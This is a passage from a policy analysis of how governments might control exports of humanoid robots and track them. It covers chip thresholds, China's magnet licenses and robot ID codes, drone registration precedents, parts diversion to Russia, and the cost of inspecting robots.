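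That exemption may not last another product generation. Thor's predecessor, Orin, had a TPP of about 1,100, so Thor was nearly four times as powerful. A successor only 16% faster than Thor would reach the 4,800 limit. BIS would then have to decide whether to raise the limit for robot computers or restrict them along with data-center chips, and how to treat a finished robot that contains one.

Restricting exports of Nvidia's robot computers would affect Chinese robot makers, since Unitree and others sell robots that contain them. These companies could switch to Chinese chips, use two weaker chips in place of one, or run some of the AI on a remote server. A remote server can plan a robot's next task, but the robot needs a fast computer on board to keep its balance. The restriction would probably make Chinese robots worse or more expensive for a few years without stopping production.

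### China's magnet licenses

Magnets provide the best evidence of what controls on parts can achieve. Since April 2025, China has required licenses to export seven rare-earth elements and magnets that contain some of them. Most robot magnets are mainly neodymium, iron and boron, which are not on that list. But manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium, which are both controlled, to keep the magnets strong when a motor gets hot. A company could avoid these two elements by using larger or cooler-running motors, but those are hard to fit into a humanoid's knee.

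Within weeks, Musk said the controls had affected Optimus. At the Chinese government's request, Tesla gave assurances that it would not use the magnets for military purposes, according to Neowin's *China export restrictions hit Elon Musk's Optimus robots*. Tesla still told investors it hoped to have thousands of the robots working in its factories that year, so the episode shows that China could make Tesla ask for permission but not that it stopped the program.

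In October 2025 China announced much wider rules. According to a Chinese-language article on Mondaq, they would have applied even to some magnets made outside China, if controlled Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or one cent for a $10 magnet. The rules resembled the American ones on foreign-made chips, but the 0.1% threshold was extremely low. China would generally have refused licenses for military users and reviewed applications for advanced chips case by case.

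China suspended the October rules the next month as part of a trade truce. In return, the United States suspended its 50% ownership rule. This is stronger evidence of leverage than Tesla's experience, because China used its control over rare earths to get an American export control suspended. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, but Bloomberg reports that the truce runs through January.

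The truce left the April licenses in place, and China has since become stricter in some ways. In June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce revised its system for the public to report violations of its controls on strategic minerals (MOFCOM (2026)). It also banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organizations, including the marine-robot maker Jaia Robotics and two companies trying to build an American magnet industry, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth (ChemRadar's *Dual-Use Exports to the U.S. Further Restricted*).

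Each time China uses this leverage, it gives other countries more reason to pay for their own mines and magnet plants. China's advantage should eventually shrink, but a robot company that needs magnets next month cannot wait for a new plant.

### Robot makers and researchers

Some Chinese robot makers have more to lose from the November rules than others. UBTech says the rules have no direct effect on its business, and analysts at the bank Citi note that it sells most of its humanoids in China. Unitree earns over 40% of its revenue abroad, and its shares fell 8% the day after the announcement. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia expects some makers to try moving production overseas. The controls on know-how could make that difficult, because a factory abroad needs the designs as well as the parts.

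China's commerce ministry called the FCC's ban protectionism disguised as national security and asked the United States to withdraw it, according to Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* (2026).

Both sets of rules affect American researchers, who may end up worse off than either government intends. Unitree has sold thousands of humanoids to universities and other robot makers for research. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports that American software developers rely heavily on Chinese machines. Sayan Mitra, a robotics professor at the University of Illinois, told CNN that replacing Chinese humanoids with American ones could cost ten times as much. Labs can keep the robots they have and buy more of the authorized models, but they will fall behind as newer models come out elsewhere.

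Security officials and their supporters see this reliance as a reason to act sooner. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, warned in March 2026 that China could use its control over robot parts to leave startups without hardware or force them to use worse substitutes. The FCC's ban restricts the robots but leaves American companies just as dependent on the parts. It would have helped to develop other suppliers first, or at least to count parts from allied countries toward the 65%.

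Unitree's main American distributor is trying to move into manufacturing on Long Island, New York. Assembling Chinese parts there would not satisfy the FCC, so the distributor would need mostly American components or a conditional approval. To build Unitree's robots, it would also need Unitree's know-how, and from 29 December Unitree will need a Chinese license to share much of that know-how.

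## Registering and inspecting robots

To monitor robots, a government would have to identify, register, locate and inspect each one and check how its owner uses it. Monitoring AI chips involves the same tasks, but a chip stays in its rack, while a robot can leave the building, work in someone's home and take on a new job after a software update. China has made a serious start on identifying and registering robots.

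### China's identity code for humanoids

On 22 May 2026 a standards committee backed by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a platform that gives each humanoid robot a 29-character code, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives the position of each part, and Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains what the parts are for:

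| Characters | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country of origin | Tracing robots across borders |
| 3–6 | Manufacturer | Finding the responsible company |
| 7–12 | Product model | Looking up technical specifications |
| 13–29 | Serial number | Telling apart robots of the same model |

The main aim is to establish blame when something goes wrong. The committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, argues in Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026) that without trustworthy data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defective product. The standard behind the code therefore covers a robot's whole life. A repair company needs authorization to replace a key part, and must then relink the code to the robot and retest it. Manufacturers must recall robots with common defects, and nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped one, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate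 booming humanoid robot sector* (2026).

These rules cover safety and liability rather than arms control, but they could help export investigators. An investigator could use the code on a robot found abroad to identify its manufacturer, then ask the manufacturer who bought it.

Robot companies helped to run the committee. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names executives of Unitree and its competitor AgiBot as deputy chairmen under Xie, who comes from the ministry. This probably made companies more willing to join the platform. By early June it covered more than 100 companies and had assigned codes to over 28,000 robots of 200 models, including all of Unitree's.

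Only group standards existed in June, according to Guangming Daily. Industry associations issue these, and Chinese companies can choose whether to follow them, so Xinhua's description of the system as a strict "no code, no market access" rule was premature at the time.

### From a voluntary code to a register of all robots

In early November MIIT published a draft regulation that would require codes for every kind of robot, including factory arms. The coding standard it relies on is also voluntary, but IT之家 points out that a regulation can make such a standard binding in practice by citing it. The comment period ran until 5 December. CFi's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) describes the procedure:

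1. The manufacturer applies for codes on an official platform, normally for no more than three times its previous year's production.
2. Before a robot leaves the factory, the manufacturer stores the code in it digitally and marks it in forms that people and machines can read. The marks must last for the robot's lifetime.
3. The manufacturer reports the code to the platform within 20 working days of marking the robot.
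4. The platform cancels any code from the previous year that the manufacturer has not reported by 31 January.

For robots already on the market, manufacturers would report their own serial numbers.

The limit in the first step leaves room for cheating. A company that built 1,000 robots last year could get 3,000 codes and put some of the spares on robots it never reports. MIIT has good reason to set a generous limit, since production is growing so fast. An official said in October that China had made over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and would make over 100,000 for the full year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The 20-day reporting period is a smaller weakness, but it is long enough for a robot to reach another country before its code is on file.

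More importantly, only manufacturers report under this procedure. Later owners do not have to report a sale or a move, so the register would show which robots exist but not where they are.

Even a list of existing robots would be an improvement. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites an industry report that Chinese companies shipped over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the same period at only about 19,100. The two sources may define a humanoid differently. Until someone reconciles their figures, no one can say what share of China's humanoids the 28,000 codes cover.

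On 2 December the ministry announced plans for nine mandatory national standards, beginning with electrical safety for humanoids, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). A proposed ethics standard would require each humanoid to have a unique, tamper-proof identifier.

Anyone who can read a robot's "tamper-proof" code can also copy it onto another robot of the same model. To prove its identity, a robot would need a secret key in its computer, as a chip does for attestation. If the owner replaced that computer, the robot would lose the key and could no longer prove its identity.

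### What happened with drones

Drones are the closest precedent for registering robots, because they are also mobile machines that ordinary people buy. The US Federal Aviation Administration began requiring owners to register drones in December 2015. A court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year. It now applies to drones over 250 grams, and to lighter ones that people fly for work.

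A hobbyist registers once and puts the same number on every drone they own, so the FAA's registration total is not a count of drones. Registrations expire after three years, and the total fell from roughly 1.7 million in 2020 to under 900,000 in 2021, after the oldest hobby registrations expired. Some of those owners had probably lost interest or crashed their drones, while others kept flying without renewing. The register does not record which owners kept flying, so it cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate.

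China's plan avoids part of this problem by making the manufacturer responsible. A company with a factory and a brand is much easier to find than a hobbyist who has let a registration lapse. But if nobody reports when a robot breaks down for good, the Chinese register will also slowly fill with machines that no longer exist.

Since September 2023, the FAA's remote identification rule has required most drones that need registration to broadcast an identifier, their position and the position of the operator or takeoff point by radio while they fly. Nearby phones can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a name. Many newer drones broadcast automatically. Owners of older ones had to buy a separate transmitter or fly only in approved areas, and because transmitters were in short supply, the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024.

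Complying with drone identification rules does not help much if nobody uses the information the drones broadcast. In June 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reported in *Drones: Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* that police agencies knew little about remote identification or how to use it in investigations.

A similar signal would be less useful for robots. Officials have an obvious reason to look for a drone over a stadium, and its short-range signal carries well in the open. Walls would weaken the signal from a humanoid in a warehouse, so an official would have to be just outside the building to receive it. Robots could instead report their location over the internet, or answer the kind of timed check proposed for chips. That could show which country a robot is in, as long as it is online, but not whether it had moved to another company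 across town.

The MIIT committee also plans standards for electronic geofencing, which stops a machine from working outside a permitted area. Manufacturers can remove such limits unless the law requires them. DJI, the largest drone maker, used to block flights in many restricted areas automatically, but in January 2025 it replaced those blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

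### Western parts in Russian weapons

If whole robots are hard to track, a government might try to track their parts. The war in Ukraine has tested this on a large scale, because investigators can take captured weapons apart.

Byrne, Somerville and colleagues examined 27 Russian military systems for *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), published by the London think tank RUSI. They found at least 450 different foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. Only about 80 were subject to US export controls. The rest were ordinary parts of the kind also used in cars and household appliances.

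Markings on such parts can show when they were made. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that documents captured weapons, examined a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024 and found more than 290 foreign components. About half had readable date codes, and over three-quarters of those dated from 2021 to 2023. North Korea could still put recently made foreign electronics into a missile despite having been under UN sanctions since 2006. Investigators can use the markings to trace a part to its manufacturer and perhaps the first customer, but they tend to lose track of it among later resellers.

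The United States and its allies responded with broader controls. They agreed on a list of 50 customs categories of goods that Russia needs most for its weapons, including processors and memory chips. The European Union required exporters of many such goods to ban resale to Russia in their contracts. In December 2023, the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry.

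Trade adapted quickly. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia's imports of these battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their pre-sanctions level. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment found that China's share of Russia's supply rose from about a third in 2021 to nearly nine-tenths in 2023. China's monthly shipments peaked at more than $600 million in December 2023 and then fell by about half, which suggests that the threat to banks worked better than the lists of goods.

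The effect on prices is clearer. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies found that the prices Russia paid China for export-controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers of the same goods.

An army will pay 87% more for a few-dollar chip that it needs to guide a missile. A company trying to sell humanoids for $20,000 is much less able to absorb such an increase, especially on expensive parts like joints. Controls on common parts may therefore hurt the commercial robot industry more than a military program that needs a few hundred machines, so they may be poorly suited to keeping robots out of armies.

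The same supply of parts also weakens a register of whole robots. An owner can keep a robot running for years on replacement motors, gears and batteries. With enough spare parts and some skill, a workshop can even assemble a robot that never had a code, whereas nobody can build an H100 from spare parts.

### Visiting 100,000 robots

Suppose one inspectorate is responsible for 100,000 AI chips in a single data center, and another for 100,000 robots, five at each of 20,000 sites. In both cases 1% of the machines are missing, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing machine. If each inspectorate picks machines at random from an accurate list, it needs to check about 300.

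This estimate assumes that inspectors work in pairs. At five minutes a chip, the visit to the data center takes five days including travel and paperwork, or 10 inspector-days. The 300 robots are at almost 300 different sites. If a pair inspects one site a day, including travel, inspecting the robots takes 600 inspector-days.

| | 100,000 chips at one site | 100,000 robots at 20,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
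| Visits to check a sample of 300 | 1 | About 300 |
| Inspector-days for the sample | 10 | About 600 |
| Visits to check every machine | 1 long one | 20,000 |
| Inspector-days for every machine | About 2,100 | 40,000 |

If BIS's 11 officers abroad did nothing but inspect robots, each working 220 days a year, they could check the sample in about three months but would need more than 16 years to check every robot once.

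The ratio of 60 to 1 depends on the assumptions. In a city where a pair of inspectors could visit three sites a day, the sample would take 200 inspector-days, still 20 times as many as for the chips. Inspectors could save travel by checking all five robots at each of 60 sites. This would still give a 95% chance of finding a gap if the missing robots had disappeared one at a time from different sites, but only about 45% if sites had lost all five of their robots.

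A robot's absence is also harder to interpret than a chip's. A missing chip usually means a repair or a diversion, and the data center should have a record of the repair. A robot could be in a workshop, on loan to another branch or out on a job. If at any time 3% of robots were away for innocent reasons and 1% were really missing, a sample of 300 would include about nine of the first group and three of the second, and inspectors would have to follow up on each one.

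Inspectors would also find it harder to get access to robots than to data centers, which are commercial buildings with reception and compliance staff. Some robots will be in private homes, where an inspector would generally need the resident's consent or a warrant. Others will be in hospitals, where patients have a strong claim to privacy, or on military bases.

Inspecting by live video would remove most of the travel. It may suit robots better than servers, because a robot can demonstrate that it works. The inspector could ask the owner to show the code and have the robot perform a random series of movements, while its computer signs a random number with a secret key to prove its identity. At 15 minutes each, 300 calls would take 75 hours. Inspectors could visit only the owners who did not answer or whose robots failed the test. Manufacturers would first have to build in the keys, and many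 existing robots may never have them.

### Checking what a robot does

Even if an inspector finds the right robot in the right building, it may carry boxes during the visit and patrol a prison or a border the next day with the same motors. Its software and the equipment its owner gives it determine which job it does.

An owner can change a device after an inspector has approved it, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. They conclude that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

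They consider four ways to show that a device follows the rules. First, a government could open up the hardware to show that the AI has no control over certain functions, such as firing a weapon. Second, it could show that the onboard computer, memory or power supply is too weak for full autonomy. Both seem technically possible, but governments have good reason to refuse, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. A government could also get around the first check by having a remote computer send the command to fire, at least while the radio link held.

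The third way is to prove that the device contains an approved AI model and no other. This would need special hardware that nobody is known to have built. One version permanently locks the model and the device together, which avoids the update problem because the model can never be updated. Few owners would accept a robot that they couldn't update to fix security flaws.

The last way is to check how people use the device. Its computer could enforce simple rules, much as civilian GPS receivers must stop working at the speeds and altitudes of a ballistic missile. It could also keep a log for neutral analysts to examine later. To prevent tampering, the device would regularly send out a short cryptographic fingerprint of the log. An army could then keep the contents secret until a conflict was over, but could not rewrite them. But a review years later can only lead to punishment for a violation,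 and other governments may not trust a system with such a long delay.

Harack and colleagues chose weapons as the hardest case, and they note that civilian devices may allow methods they left out. A warehouse operator has trade secrets but no enemy studying its robots for weaknesses, so it could probably accept a log that an army would refuse.

China's platform may already collect some useful data. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that it logs joint wear, battery status and AI training data. Joint wear, a little like a car's mileage, shows how hard a robot has worked but not what it was doing. More detailed logs would conflict with privacy. The proposed ethics standard would make companies delete data within set time limits and irreversibly erase everything on a robot when they scrap it. That would protect a family whose robot has recorded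 their bedroom, but it would also destroy the evidence an inspector needs.

### Factories, updates and the most capable robots

Since following every robot is impractical, a government could concentrate on a point where there is less to check.

**Factories.** The MIIT platform covers a little over 100 companies. Sending two inspectors to each of 100 companies for a day every three months would take 800 inspector-days a year. The inspectors could compare the codes a company has used with the parts it has bought. For example, a company that bought 30,000 joints but reported 500 robots with 25 joints each would have to account for the other 17,500. Some would be spares or stock, so the comparison works better over several visits than in one.

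Factory inspections would give a fairly reliable count of new robots without anyone having to enter a home. American inspectors monitored a Soviet missile factory in a similar way. But nearly all the factories that make humanoid robots are in China, so foreign inspectors could visit them only if Beijing agreed. Inspectors would also miss workshops that assembled robots from spare parts.

**Software updates.** A manufacturer could refuse updates to any robot that is unregistered or in the wrong country. This would cost very little and could reach robots that inspectors never see. It works best against owners who depend on the manufacturer for new abilities, and worst against an army that has its own engineers and is willing to keep its robots offline. Owners may also be able to change the software without the manufacturer's permission, since researchers have used security flaws to take over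 four Unitree models.

Update controls would also give the manufacturer, and perhaps its government, a way to disable robots in other countries. American officials already worry about Chinese robots for similar reasons. Buyers might object less to the power to withhold new features than to the power to switch a robot off.

Governments have accepted strict limits on nuclear weapons but not on most conventional arms, and Harack and colleagues expect any agreement on AI weapons to focus on those that pose the greatest risks. Similarly, inspecting only the most capable robots would keep the work manageable. If 2% of the 100,000 robots were in this restricted class, spread across 400 sites, sending two inspectors to each site for one day a year would take 800 inspector-days.

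This looks like the best use of site visits, with factory inspections to count everything else. The class is hard to define, however. Strength, speed, range and resistance to heat depend largely on hardware, and an inspector can measure them. But skill depends mostly on software, and a robot that was harmless at its last inspection could download new skills overnight. Limiting onboard computing power would help somewhat, but a robot with a good connection can use a data center's instead. Hardware limits are therefore better suited to keeping heavy, fast or rugged machines away from certain users than to controlling an ordinary humanoid's skills.
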